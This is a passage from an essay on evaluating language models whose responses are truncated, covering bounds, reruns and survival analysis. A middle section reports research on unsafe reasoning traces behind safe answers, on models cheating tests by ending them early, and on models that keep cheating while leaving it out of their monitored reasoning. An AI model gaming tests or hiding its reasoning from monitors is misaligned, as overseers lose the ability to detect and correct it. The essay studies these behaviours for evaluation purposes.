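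Some models that can reason do so only when the developer asks. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The requests contained no reasoning setting, so each model ran in its default mode. Akimitsu used provider documentation, routing data and a test of each model to separate those that reason by default from those that can reason but did not in these calls. An evaluator can run a similar test by sending a few hard questions and checking whether the reasoning count is above zero.

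The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. If Akimitsu had instead classified models by whether they can reason, the reasoning group would have included some that had not reasoned, which could have hidden a real difference.

Akimitsu also left 133 responses unscored because they were still cut off after retries. They make up 0.3% of the 45,600 planned responses and are spread evenly over the experimental conditions, so they can hardly have changed the main result. They could matter more for the ranking of the models. Each model gave 1,200 responses, so if most of the 133 came from a single wordy model, that model would be missing about a tenth of its results.

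### The 516-token reports

In mid-2026, developers began to suspect that OpenAI was secretly cutting off GPT-5.5's reasoning. The reports go back to a GitHub issue from late June, *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, by vguptaa45. In the logs of OpenAI's Codex harness, vguptaa45 found that an unusual number of GPT-5.5 responses had used exactly 516 reasoning tokens, with smaller clusters around 1,034 and 1,552.

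*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens*, a blog post, repeats the figures from the issue but describes the pattern as truncation. It gives a truncation rate of 44.0% for GPT-5.5, compared with 1.3% for all other models combined. Only 3,363 of the 390,195 responses in the data (0.9%) used exactly 516 tokens, so the 44.0% must be a share of a much smaller group, apparently GPT-5.5 responses with at least 516 reasoning tokens.

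The post also presents monthly rates as evidence that the problem was getting worse. They rose from 0.11% in February to 53.30% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to *GPT-5.5 Drops* (2026), so the February and March figures must describe other models. The rate may have jumped in May only because vguptaa45 had switched to GPT-5.5.

The clusters are unlikely to be due to chance, because ordinary response lengths would not pile up on one exact number. They are evenly spaced, 518 tokens apart, which suggests that something in the system works in blocks of about 512 tokens. A server that stops the reasoning at the end of a block would produce this pattern, but so would a model that has learned to finish there, or a system that gives a small budget to tasks it judges to be easy. According to the blog post, vguptaa45 did not claim that the pattern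 proves hidden truncation, and OpenAI had not explained it.

Another user's small test, which ran the same hard problem ten times, suggests that the short responses were worse. Four runs used exactly 516 reasoning tokens and were wrong, while six used between 6,000 and 8,000 and were right. If reasoning length and correctness were unrelated, the four wrong answers would fall on the four short runs only once in 210 times. The result also makes a simple counting error less likely, since miscounting tokens would not make the answers wrong. Six runs went far beyond 516 tokens, so that number was not a fixed limit. Users also reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt brought back longer reasoning, which fits a misjudgement of difficulty better than a fixed cut-off.

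A full trace would help show whether the reasoning was forced to stop, because a forced stop would often leave an unfinished sentence. With only a token count for each response, the evaluator can plot the distribution of counts and compare the accuracy of responses in a cluster with that of the rest. The average count is much less useful. In the ten-run test, it would have been about 4,400 tokens, and no run came close to that length. The cut-off rate would not reveal the problem either if, as in these reports, the model still gives an answer and the reply looks complete.

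### Behaviour that appears only in the trace

Hidden reasoning can also make a model look safer than an open one that behaves the same way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1 and to R1-70B, a smaller model trained to imitate it. They had GPT-4o judge the reasoning trace and the final answer separately, using the same instructions. These are the percentages it judged safe:

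| Test | R1, answer | R1, trace | R1-70B, answer | R1-70B, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests that break laws or company policies) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter (running harmful code) | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The largest differences are on WildGuard. R1 gave a safe answer to 33.2% of the prompts but wrote a safe trace for only 18.9%. For at least 14.3% of the prompts, or about 116 of 810, it must therefore have written an unsafe trace and then a safe answer. That is at least 43% of its safe answers. An evaluation that looked only at answers would have recorded all of these as safe. (The paper also reports that 73.9% of WildGuard attacks on R1 succeeded, which would leave 26.1% safe, so the exact levels are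 uncertain.)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues found two main patterns in these cases. In one, the model worked out how to carry out the harmful request and refused only at the end. When asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, for example, R1 considered several methods before noting that this was illegal and declining. In the other, the model recognised the risk early and looked for a safer way to help, but mentioned some related information. When asked for help evading plagiarism checkers, for example, R1 reasoned about legitimate paraphrasing. The second pattern is much less serious, so the 43% overstates how often R1 wrote down seriously harmful material before a safe answer.

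Whether an unsafe trace should count depends on what the evaluation is for. R1's users can read its reasoning, so they can see unsafe content in the trace even if the final answer is a refusal. If a provider hides the trace, users see only the final answer, which is then the better measure of direct harm. An evaluator who wants to know how the model tends to behave needs the trace in both cases.

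A token cap can widen the difference. If the cap stops R1 after it has described a method but before it refuses, the evaluator has a harmful fragment to grade. A closed model stopped at the same point returns an empty reply, which a careless scorer might count as safe.

In an invented example of the combined effect, two models each attempt 1,000 programming tasks, and the evaluator counts how often they try to cheat the tests. The models behave identically, but only one, Model A, has a readable reasoning trace.

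| Where the attempt to cheat appears | Actual number for each model | Recorded for Model A | Recorded for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the final answer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only in the trace of a finished response | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In the trace of a cut-off response | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 130 | 40 |

Model A appears to cheat in 13% of tasks and Model B in 4%. To compare them fairly, the evaluator has to use the final answers alone, which gives 4% for both. The evaluator can still publish the 13% for Model A if they make clear that Model B has no equivalent figure. The same problem arose in the original study of R1, which could compare R1's answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini (safe in 70.1% of AIR-Bench cases) but reported trace scores only for the two R1 models.

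### How much a readable trace reveals

Access to the reasoning trace can greatly increase how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, though the increase depends on the behaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. At those rates, if a model with visible reasoning and one with hidden reasoning each cheated this way 100 times, the monitor would catch about 95 cases for the first and 60 for the second.

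Other influences on a model's answer often leave no sign in the trace. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. A trace with no sign of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

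OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that current models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring about deliberate concealment. But training can still make traces less informative. In another 2025 experiment that Naru News describes, OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. The model cheated less, but it continued to cheat without mentioning it in the trace. Two open models can therefore differ in how much their traces reveal because their developers trained them differently.

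Where possible, an evaluator should use a test that doesn't need the trace. To find out whether hints influence a model, for example, they can ask each question several times with the hint and several times without it, then compare how often the model gives the hinted answer. Kraishan measured bias similarly, by comparing answers to two versions of each question, and could therefore use the same method for open and closed models.

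## Auditing a finished run and bounding the error

After a run, the evaluator can still work out, mostly from the results file, which responses are missing, why, and how much they could change the score. Before calculating that change, the evaluator counts the stop reasons, compares the finished and cut-off responses, and reads a sample of the cut-off ones.

### Counting the stop reasons

The count needs a separate row for each model, task type and experimental condition, because a low overall cut-off rate can hide a high one. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* gives such a breakdown for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that lost 185 of its 8,640 responses (2.1%) to a token limit. The tasks involve sharing out objects, forming stable pairs, choosing an apartment and scheduling a meeting, each at three problem sizes:

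| Group | Responses | Cut off | Cut-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object allocation | 2,160 | 115 | 5.3% |
| Stable matching | 2,160 | 56 | 2.6% |
| Apartment choice | 2,160 | 9 | 0.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | 2,160 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Smallest size | 2,880 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Middle size | 2,880 | 35 | 1.2% |
| Largest size | 2,880 | 149 | 5.2% |

Task type and problem size are two ways of dividing the same 185 responses. Four-fifths of the lost responses were to the largest problems, so a score based only on finished responses measures performance on a slightly easier test than the one the model took.

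The count should also include models missing from the results table. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) had three models answer each of the 500 MATH-500 problems 30 times, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 of the 45,000 responses hit the cap. Chen had also planned to include a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, but stopped its run after three hours, before scoring any responses. The model had finished 4,354 of its 15,000 responses within twelve minutes, then slowed to about 1.2 a minute and reached only 4,565. Two of its eight trial requests had already hit the cap, so very long responses probably caused the slowdown. The published cut-off rate therefore excludes the model that may well have had the highest rate.

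### Comparing the finished and cut-off groups

The evaluator then compares the finished and cut-off responses on everything known before the model answered, such as difficulty, prompt length, hosting company and time of day. For a numerical trait, a convenient measure is the standardised mean difference, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) used it to check that the groups in a randomised trial had similar prompts, and accepted only differences below 0.1. The same threshold works here.

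Johnson and Lee's trial also shows why the comparison should cover more than the experimental condition. They tested whether shortening prompts saves money. They took 1,199 instructions from a working system of AI agents, randomly assigned each to its original form or one of five kinds of shortening, and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the first 358 calls succeeded. Every later call failed, mostly because the API credit had run out, which had nothing to do with length limits.

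Each of the six groups had about 200 prompts and lost between 138 and 142 of them, so it is probably fair to compare the groups on the calls that succeeded. But those calls were not typical of the full set. In the group with unshortened prompts, they averaged 107 input tokens, compared with about 180 for the full set. The requests presumably went out in an order related to prompt length, so the billing failure removed mostly long prompts. Johnson and Lee therefore limit their conclusions to the calls that succeeded.

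### Unfinished reasoning, loops and early stops

Reading a sample of 30 to 50 incomplete responses per model is usually enough to identify the main cause. Some responses will have still been making progress when they hit the cap, some will have been stuck in a loop, and some will have stopped on their own before giving an answer. A higher cap helps only in the first case.

Chen's test for loops compares the last 4,096 tokens of a response with the same text shifted by up to 2,048 tokens. At a shift of 12, for example, each token is compared with the one 12 places earlier. A response counts as a loop if at least 95% of the positions match at some shift. In 25 of the 31 capped responses, every position matched, and four of those repeated a single token. The other six also had very few distinct tokens near the end, so probably few of the 31 were still making progress.

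A repeating ending does not quite prove that a response would never finish. Five long responses from Llama-3.3-70B repeated themselves for a while and then stopped normally. For the two Nemotron models in the study, however, no finished response ended as repetitively as the capped ones. Evaluators can't apply this test to hidden reasoning because it requires the tokens.

Responses that stop early, like the unclosed traces in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, are easy to miss because their stop reason looks normal. After one kind of fine-tuning in that study, Olmo-3-7B left 55.1% of its GSM8K traces incomplete, and nearly all of these ended well short of the limit. Of the 44.9% of responses with a complete trace, 92.2% were right, so an evaluator who dropped every incomplete trace would have reported 92.2% accuracy instead of the overall 41.4%.

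The same problem appears on a small scale in Chen's study. Nemotron Super 49B hit the cap 16 times and ended another 13 responses without closing the reasoning trace. Counting only stop reasons would have missed those 13.

In the calculations below, unfinished reasoning counts as missing data. A true loop counts as a failure. An early stop also counts as a failure, because the evaluator's limit did not cause it.

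### Multiplying the cut-off rate by the pass-rate gap

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a quick numerical check for truncation. Their evaluation method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time. It covers harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, instructions with constraints, and pressure to agree with a false claim. For each model and category, they multiply $r$, the share of responses cut off, by $\Delta$, the pass rate of the cut-off responses minus that of the finished ones. They flag the result if $|r\Delta| \ge 0.04$.

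Among nine reference models, the check flagged one of 36 combinations of model and category. This was Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful requests, where 22.9% of responses were cut off and the gap was −0.44, for a product of magnitude 0.10. The responses were cut off because the model got stuck in a loop of adding accent marks. Among five further models, the check first flagged eight of 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues then raised the cap for two reasoning models, corrected a grading fault and reran one category, after which three flags remained.

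The largest remaining one was Phi-4-reasoning-plus on instructions with constraints. The cap cut off 48.5% of its responses, and the gap was −0.45:

$$0.485 \times 0.45 = 0.218.$$

Wang and colleagues describe this product as an upper bound on how far truncation could shift the pass rate. The algebra does not support that. Let $p_f$ be the pass rate of the finished responses and $p_c$ that of the cut-off ones, so that $\Delta = p_c - p_f$. The overall pass rate is

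$$(1-r)\,p_f + r\,p_c = p_f + r\Delta.$$

The product therefore equals the overall pass rate minus the pass rate among finished responses. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, this means dropping the cut-off responses would raise the pass rate by about 22 points.

The true worst case is larger. If every cut-off response that failed would have passed with more tokens, the pass rate would rise by $r(1-p_c)$. Since $p_f$ cannot exceed 1,

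$$r(1-p_c) \ge r(p_f-p_c) = r\,|\Delta|$$

whenever the gap is negative. So the product is the smallest value that this worst case could have. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the possible rise is at least 21.8 points and could be as much as 48.5.

The check can also miss serious truncation. Suppose a cap cuts off half of a model's responses, and the grader passes 40% of both the finished and the cut-off ones. The product is zero, yet the model's eventual pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. In the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 14.0% of its responses to harmful requests cut off, with a gap of −0.12. The product is only 0.017 in size, so the check did not flag it, but the eventual pass rate is uncertain over a range of 14 points. So Wang and colleagues are not justified in concluding that truncation could shift the unflagged results by less than 4 points.

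The product still shows how much the choice between two published scores matters. A rerun could also be worthwhile where the product is large. When pressured to agree with false claims, Phi-4-reasoning-plus originally had 95.7% of its responses cut off, with a gap of −0.31. With a cap of 24,287 tokens, the cutoff rate fell to 8.1% and the product fell from about 0.30 to 0.02.

### Worst-case bounds

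A real worst-case bound needs only the number of right answers and the number of cut-off responses. The one unknown is $E[Y \mid S=0]$, the share of cut-off responses that would have ended in a right answer. It must lie between 0 and 1, which gives

$$E[YS] \;\le\; E[Y] \;\le\; E[YS] + P(S=0).$$

The lower bound is the within-budget score, and the upper bound exceeds it by the cut-off rate. If the grader gave credit for cut-off responses, the evaluator has to remove that credit first, since a response that already contained the right number could still have ended with a different answer.

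In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-OSS-120B got 7,211 of 8,640 tasks right and left 185 unfinished, so the bounds on its accuracy are 7,211 / 8,640 = 83.46% and (7,211 + 185) / 8,640 = 85.60%. The finished-only score of 85.29% is close to the upper bound because leaving out the 185 unfinished responses has the same effect as counting about 158 of them as right, which is optimistic for responses that came mostly from the largest problems.

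The bounds widen when a score combines several responses, as with the groups of six tasks described earlier. For matched pairs, where both answers must be right, the bounds run from 70.12% to 73.45%, a range of 3.3 points compared with 2.1 for single tasks.

Bounds can be narrow enough to support a firm conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right kind of response 83.46% of the time, but only 32.57% of its responses also had the right content. Counting every cut-off response as a pass would raise the lower figure only to 34.71%, so truncation can't explain the large gap.

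Worst-case bounds do not include sampling error. Subtracting the usual margin of error from the lower bound and adding it to the upper one roughly accounts for it. If the tasks are assumed to be independent, this widens the range for GPT-OSS-120B to about 82.7% to 86.3%.

### When the order of two models stays open

One model is certainly ahead on the questions tested if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. If the ranges overlap, the results do not settle the order. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* gave several models the same 4,320 tasks, 1,440 at each size. Claude-5-Sonnet had no cut-off responses, so its score is a single number:

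| Problem size | GPT-OSS-120B, cut off | GPT-OSS-120B, bounds | Claude-5-Sonnet | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0 | 84.3% | 88.1% | Claude |
| Middle | 15 | 85.5% to 86.5% | 88.3% | Claude |
| Largest | 77 | 80.8% to 86.2% | 85.3% | Undecided |
| All | 92 | 83.5% to 85.7% | 87.3% | Claude |

The overall order is clear, but the order on the largest problems depends on how the cut-off responses are treated. GPT-OSS-120B got 1,164 of these tasks right and Claude got 1,228, so GPT-OSS-120B would be ahead if at least 65 of its 77 cut-off responses (84%) would have been right if they had finished. Dropping the cut-off responses would put it just ahead of Claude, because 85.4% of its finished responses at that size were right. It is much more likely, though, that the cut-off responses would have been right less often than the finished ones, which would leave Claude in the lead.

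This calculation is often more informative than the bounds. When the ranges overlap, the evaluator can also state how often the cut-off responses would have to be right to change the order, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

When two models are very close, even a tiny number of cut-offs can leave the order open. In Chen's study, Nemotron Nano 9B got 14,420 of 15,000 responses right and hit the cap nine times. Nemotron Super 49B got 14,413 right and hit the cap 16 times. The upper bound for both is 14,429, so the ranges overlap. Here, the loop test narrows them. Eight of Nano's capped responses and 14 of Super's were exact loops. Counting those as failures leaves Nano with 14,420 or 14,421 right answers and Super with at most 14,415, which puts Nano ahead in this sample. (The lead is far too small to be statistically significant, so it is no evidence that Nano is the better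 model.)

### Weighting the finished responses

Bounds are safe but can be too wide to use. If the evaluator is willing to assume that the recorded traits explain the link between finishing and being right, inverse probability weighting gives a single estimate. Each finished response stands in for similar responses that were cut off. Let $e(X) = P(S=1 \mid X)$ be the chance that a response with recorded traits $X$ finishes. The estimate over $n$ attempts is

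$$\hat{E}[Y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{S_i Y_i}{e(X_i)}.$$

Weighting works because a share $e(X)$ of the responses with the same traits finishes, so dividing the number that finished by $e(X)$ recovers the size of the whole group. In the earlier invented test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, 90% of the easy responses and 50% of the hard ones finished. Each finished easy response therefore gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and each finished hard one a weight of 2. The 81 right answers to easy questions then count as 90, and the 20 right answers to hard ones count as 40. The estimate is 130 out of 200, or 65%, which matches the result of averaging the two tiers. Weighting becomes more useful when there are many traits, or when traits such as prompt length don't divide easily into tiers.

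The method breaks down if responses to some kinds of question almost never finish. Suppose only two of the 100 hard responses finish. Each gets a weight of 50, so the estimated accuracy on hard questions can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each finished response. With 90 finished easy responses and two hard ones, it is about 8, which means the 92 responses give an estimate only about as precise as eight equally weighted ones would.

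If no hard response finishes, $e(X)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Software may hide this problem because a fitted $e(X)$ rarely reaches exactly zero. It then reports an estimate based entirely on the easy questions.

Johnson and Lee's trial is an extreme case. A call's chance of success fell from one to zero when the credit ran out, so no weighting can make the first 358 calls represent the other 841 if position in the queue matters. Weighting by prompt length would be more reasonable, since the cause of the failures was unrelated to the prompts' content. But long prompts seem to have been scarce among the successes, so a few calls would carry much of the weight.

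A sensible compromise is to use weighting for the kinds of question whose responses finish reasonably often and worst-case bounds for the rest. Suppose one of the two finished hard responses in the example is right. The evaluator can estimate 90% for the easy half, but knows only that the hard half lies between 1% and 99%, so the overall score is between 45.5% and 94.5%. This range is wide because so few hard responses finished. Weighting can't remove selection on traits that nobody recorded, even when plenty of responses finish for every kind of question.

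### Rerunning, continuing or forcing an answer

More data is usually better than more statistics. The evaluator has several ways to get it, and they measure different things:

| Remedy | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun all attempts at the affected questions with a higher cap | The score at the higher cap | Cost |
| Continue each response from where it stopped | What the original responses would have reached | Needs the full trace and a way to resume it |
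| Force an answer from the unfinished trace | How well the model answers from partial reasoning | Can be worse than no reasoning |
| Retry at the same cap until a response finishes | The finished-only score on each question | Keeps much of the bias |

Rerunning with a higher cap works well when the original cap was too low. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* raised GPT-OSS-120B's limit from 2,048 to 3,072 and then 6,144 tokens, keeping the responses that had already finished. In the last round, 515 of 577 reruns finished. When most of the truncated responses are stuck in loops, as in Chen's study, a higher cap mainly uses more compute.

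The cleanest remedy is to continue each truncated response from where it stopped. A language model produces each token from the text before it, so a resumed response has the same chance of ending in a right answer as one that never stopped, provided the evaluator keeps the same settings and resumes from the saved tokens rather than the saved text, which software may divide into tokens differently. Open-weight models usually allow this, but when a model's reasoning is hidden, the evaluator doesn't have the text to resume.

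Forcing an answer means closing the trace where it stopped and having the model answer from its reasoning so far. This takes little compute, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. In *Broken Chains*, Gemini did far worse on AIME problems with its reasoning cut short than with no reasoning. An evaluator who used such answers in place of missing ones would badly underestimate the model.

Other results from 2026 are more favourable. Nie and colleagues had a second, non-thinking run answer from unfinished MATH-500 traces, and it got 68.8% right. The non-thinking mode scored almost the same on the whole benchmark, but the questions with unfinished traces were probably harder than average, so the partial reasoning may well have helped. Oladri and colleagues also found little loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 when they closed a model's trace after only 256 tokens.

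One likely reason for the difference is that, in the two favourable tests, the model had enough space in its answer to finish some of the working. The models and problems also differed, and AIME problems are harder to finish in a few lines. An evaluator who forces answers should therefore also ask the model the same questions with reasoning switched off. If the forced answers score worse than those, they are a poor substitute for the missing ones. Either way, forced answers should be reported in a separate column, since they come from a different procedure.

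### Why retries keep the bias

Retrying a cut-off response at the same cap until one finishes looks harmless, because every question ends up with an answer. But the procedure selects short attempts. For one question, let $q$ be the chance that an attempt finishes, $a_c$ the accuracy of attempts that finish and $a_e$ the accuracy that the cut-off ones would eventually have reached. The true score is $q\,a_c + (1-q)\,a_e$. With unlimited retries, the expected score is

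$$q\,a_c + (1-q)\,q\,a_c + (1-q)^2\,q\,a_c + \dots = a_c.$$

Retrying a question until an attempt finishes gives the finished-only score for that question. If half the attempts finish and 80% of those are right, but only 20% of the unfinished attempts would have been right if allowed to finish, the true score is 50% and the score with retries is 80%.

Retries correct one part of the error. When an evaluator drops cut-off responses, hard questions count for less in the average, and retries restore their full weight. Retries don't correct the error that comes from the difference between short and long attempts at the same question.

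A rerun at a higher cap has a milder form of the same problem if the evaluator keeps the attempts that had already finished. The new attempt is a fresh draw, which may be short and easy even though the one it replaces was long. With a cap high enough for everything to finish, the expected score is

$$q\,a_c + (1-q)\,\big[q\,a_c + (1-q)\,a_e\big],$$

which is too high by $q(1-q)(a_c-a_e)$. In the example, the result is 65%, so the rerun removes only half of the 30-point error. If 90% of attempts had finished, it would remove only a tenth of a smaller error. The staged reruns in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* may have raised GPT-OSS-120B's score slightly in this way.

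The evaluator can avoid the problem by rerunning every attempt at the affected questions, including those that finished. It takes less compute to keep the finished attempts and, for each cut-off one, draw new attempts at the higher cap until one runs past the old cap. That attempt is a fair replacement because it comes from the same group of long responses as the one it replaces.

Plain retries are the right remedy when the failure was unrelated to what the model was writing. Johnson and Lee could have completed their planned trial by topping up their account and sending the remaining 841 prompts.

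## Using survival analysis on cut-off responses

Reruns take compute, and an evaluator can't rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn. Survival analysis can be applied to the existing results file. Statisticians developed it for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, and it uses the partial information in every censored case.

### Tokens in place of time

As before, $T$ is the length at which a response would end by itself. The *survival function* is the share of responses still unfinished after $t$ tokens. Textbooks write it $S(t)$, but $S$ already marks a finished response here, so call it

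$$U(t) = P(T > t).$$

The *hazard* is the chance that a response ends at token $t$, given that it has got that far:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

If the hazard is 1 in 1,000 at every token, about 37% of responses are still running after 1,000 tokens and 14% after 2,000.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates $U(t)$ from data that include cut-off cases. At each length $t_i$ where at least one response finishes, let $n_i$ be the number still running just before and $d_i$ the number that finish. The estimate multiplies the shares that carry on:

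$$\hat{U}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

A cut-off response counts in $n_i$ until it reaches its cap and then leaves the calculation.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with 100 patients. Five die at the end of the first year, and 10 of the other 95 die at the end of the second. The estimated two-year survival is $\frac{95}{100} \times \frac{85}{95} = 85\%$.

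### Why one common cap adds nothing

The 95s in that calculation cancel, leaving 85 survivors out of 100, the same result as a direct count. The Kaplan-Meier estimate matches the count whenever every response has the same cap and none goes missing for another reason. For example, if 930 of 1,000 responses finish within a cap of 16,000 tokens, the estimated share finished is exactly 93%.

*On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) makes the equivalent point for drug trials, that the simple proportion of patients with a side effect is correct when the trial follows all patients for the same time. Most benchmark runs apply one cap to all responses, so the estimator only reproduces their observed shares.

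To learn more, an evaluator needs caps that vary between responses, recorded traits of the questions, or a model that makes assumptions about the shape of the hazard.

### When the caps differ

Caps often differ between responses without anyone planning it. A prompt and its response share the context window, so a long prompt leaves less room for the response. An evaluator may also have raised the cap partway through a run.

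Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, tested the estimator on chatbot conversations, with an artificial window of 512 tokens for the prompt and reply together. A prompt of 400 tokens therefore left 112 for the reply. The dataset contained the full replies, so Nagpal could compare each method with the true share of replies under 256 tokens:

| Method | Training split of the dataset | Test split of the dataset |
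|---|---|---|
| True share | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Kaplan-Meier | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| Count cut-off replies at their recorded length | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Drop cut-off replies | 60.1% | 65.3% |

Recorded lengths are misleading because a reply cut off at 112 tokens counts as shorter than 256 tokens, however long it would have been. The Kaplan-Meier estimates were much closer, but both were slightly low. This could be because conversations with long prompts tended to have short replies, if they did, since the estimator assumes that a reply stopped at its cap would have continued like the replies still running at that length.

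Random caps satisfy this assumption by design. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions split among four caps from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, only 250 questions counted towards the score at 64,000, and its standard error was about 2.9 points. A survival estimate uses all 1,000, since even the lowest cap shows what happens in the first 8,000 tokens. Suppose the true shares of right answers by the four caps are 50%, 62%, 67% and 69%, and the shares still unfinished are 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The standard error at 64,000 tokens is then about 1.8 points. (This needs the version of the estimator that separates right from wrong answers, described below.)

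Survival analysis is riskier when responses stop for reasons other than a fixed token cap. Krstajic (2017), in *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?*, distinguishes patients who are still being followed when a study closes from patients who drop out. The closing date is usually unrelated to a patient's health, but dropping out may be related to it. A token cap fixed in advance resembles the closing date, while server crashes that mostly hit long responses resemble dropout, as does an engineer's decision to stop runs that seem stuck.

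No statistical test can determine from the lengths and stopping points alone whether the stopping was independent. Krstajic cites a 1975 proof of this by Arthur Peterson. Krstajic suggests computing the estimate with and without the dropouts, and describes the version without them as unbiased. Leaving out the dropouts works in Krstajic's simulations, which choose them at random, but it would fail for the crashing server, because the crashed responses would be mostly long ones.

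Evaluators can correct some of these problems by using recorded question traits, such as difficulty. Suppose an evaluator caps responses to most hard questions at 8,000 tokens and to most easy ones at 4,000. Beyond 4,000 tokens, the responses still under observation are mostly to hard questions, and a single estimate assumes that the stopped easy responses would have continued in the same way. Estimating each difficulty tier separately and then averaging the results avoids this assumption. Some easy questions must have the higher cap, because otherwise there are no data on easy responses beyond 4,000 tokens.

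### Right and wrong answers as competing risks

A response can end in a right answer or a wrong one, and either ending rules out the other. Statisticians call such endings competing risks. The hazard among responses still running is the sum of two *cause-specific hazards*, one for each kind of ending.

The *Aalen-Johansen estimator* extends Kaplan-Meier to this case. Satagopan and colleagues describe it as a calculation in two steps. The evaluator first estimates the share still unfinished, counting any ending as an event. At each length, they then multiply the share unfinished just before by the proportion of running responses that end in a right answer there, and add up the results:

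$$\hat{F}_{\text{right}}(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat{U}(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_{i,\text{right}}}{n_i}.$$

The same sum with wrong answers gives $\hat{F}_{\text{wrong}}(t)$. The two shares and the unfinished share always add up to 100%.

In an invented example, an evaluator randomly assigns ten responses caps of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Three responses end in correct answers, at 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, and two end in wrong answers, at 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The other five are cut off, two at 4,000 tokens and three at 8,000.

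| Tokens | Running just before | What happens | Right so far | Wrong so far | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | One right answer | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 9 | One right answer | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 8 | One wrong answer | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 7 | Two hit their cap | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 5 | One right answer | 34% | 10% | 56% |
| 6,000 | 4 | One wrong answer | 34% | 24% | 42% |
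| 8,000 | 3 | Three hit their cap | 34% | 24% | 42% |

Each response counts for 10 percentage points until 4,000 tokens, when two are cut off. The five still running then represent the 70% of responses that were unfinished, so each counts for 14 points. The correct answer at 5,000 tokens therefore adds 14 points instead of 10.

An estimated 34% of responses would be right by 8,000 tokens if all of them had that cap. Dropping the cut-off responses gives 60% (three out of five). Counting the cut-off responses as failures gives 30%, which is too low for a cap of 8,000 because two of the responses had lower caps.

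A common mistake is to run the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimator on right answers and treat wrong answers as if they were cut off. In the example, this gives

$$1 - \tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 36\%.$$

The result is too high because the calculation treats a response that has already ended in a wrong answer as if it could still produce a right one. The same calculation for wrong answers gives 34% instead of 24%. Together, the two figures imply that 70% of responses finish by 8,000 tokens, but the correct estimate is 58%.

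The error can be far larger. If 50 of 100 responses end early with wrong answers and the other 50 end later with right ones, the mistaken method estimates 100% accuracy. It therefore overstates the accuracy of models that make quick mistakes. According to *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016), the bias is upward whether or not the competing events are independent.

Medical data give some idea of the usual size of this error. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2020) studied side effects in real trials and found that the mistaken method gave risks about 1.2 times as high as the Aalen-Johansen estimator on average. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) compared the methods on 84,843 Danish hip replacements, with death as the event that competes with implant failure. The mistaken method put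 the failure rate at 4.3% after five years, compared with 4.1% for the Aalen-Johansen estimator. After ten years, when more patients had died, the estimates were 8.5% and 7.2%.

Ranstam and colleagues still see a use for the higher figure. A patient deciding on surgery may want to know how long the implant would last if they did not die first. According to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, the Kaplan-Meier figure estimates this kind of risk, as if nothing else could happen first. The equivalent for a model is how often it would be right if it could never finish with a wrong answer, which few evaluators need to know.

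### CRATER

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu build a full competing-risks model, CRATER, that predicts outcomes for new questions at any token budget up to the largest one tested.

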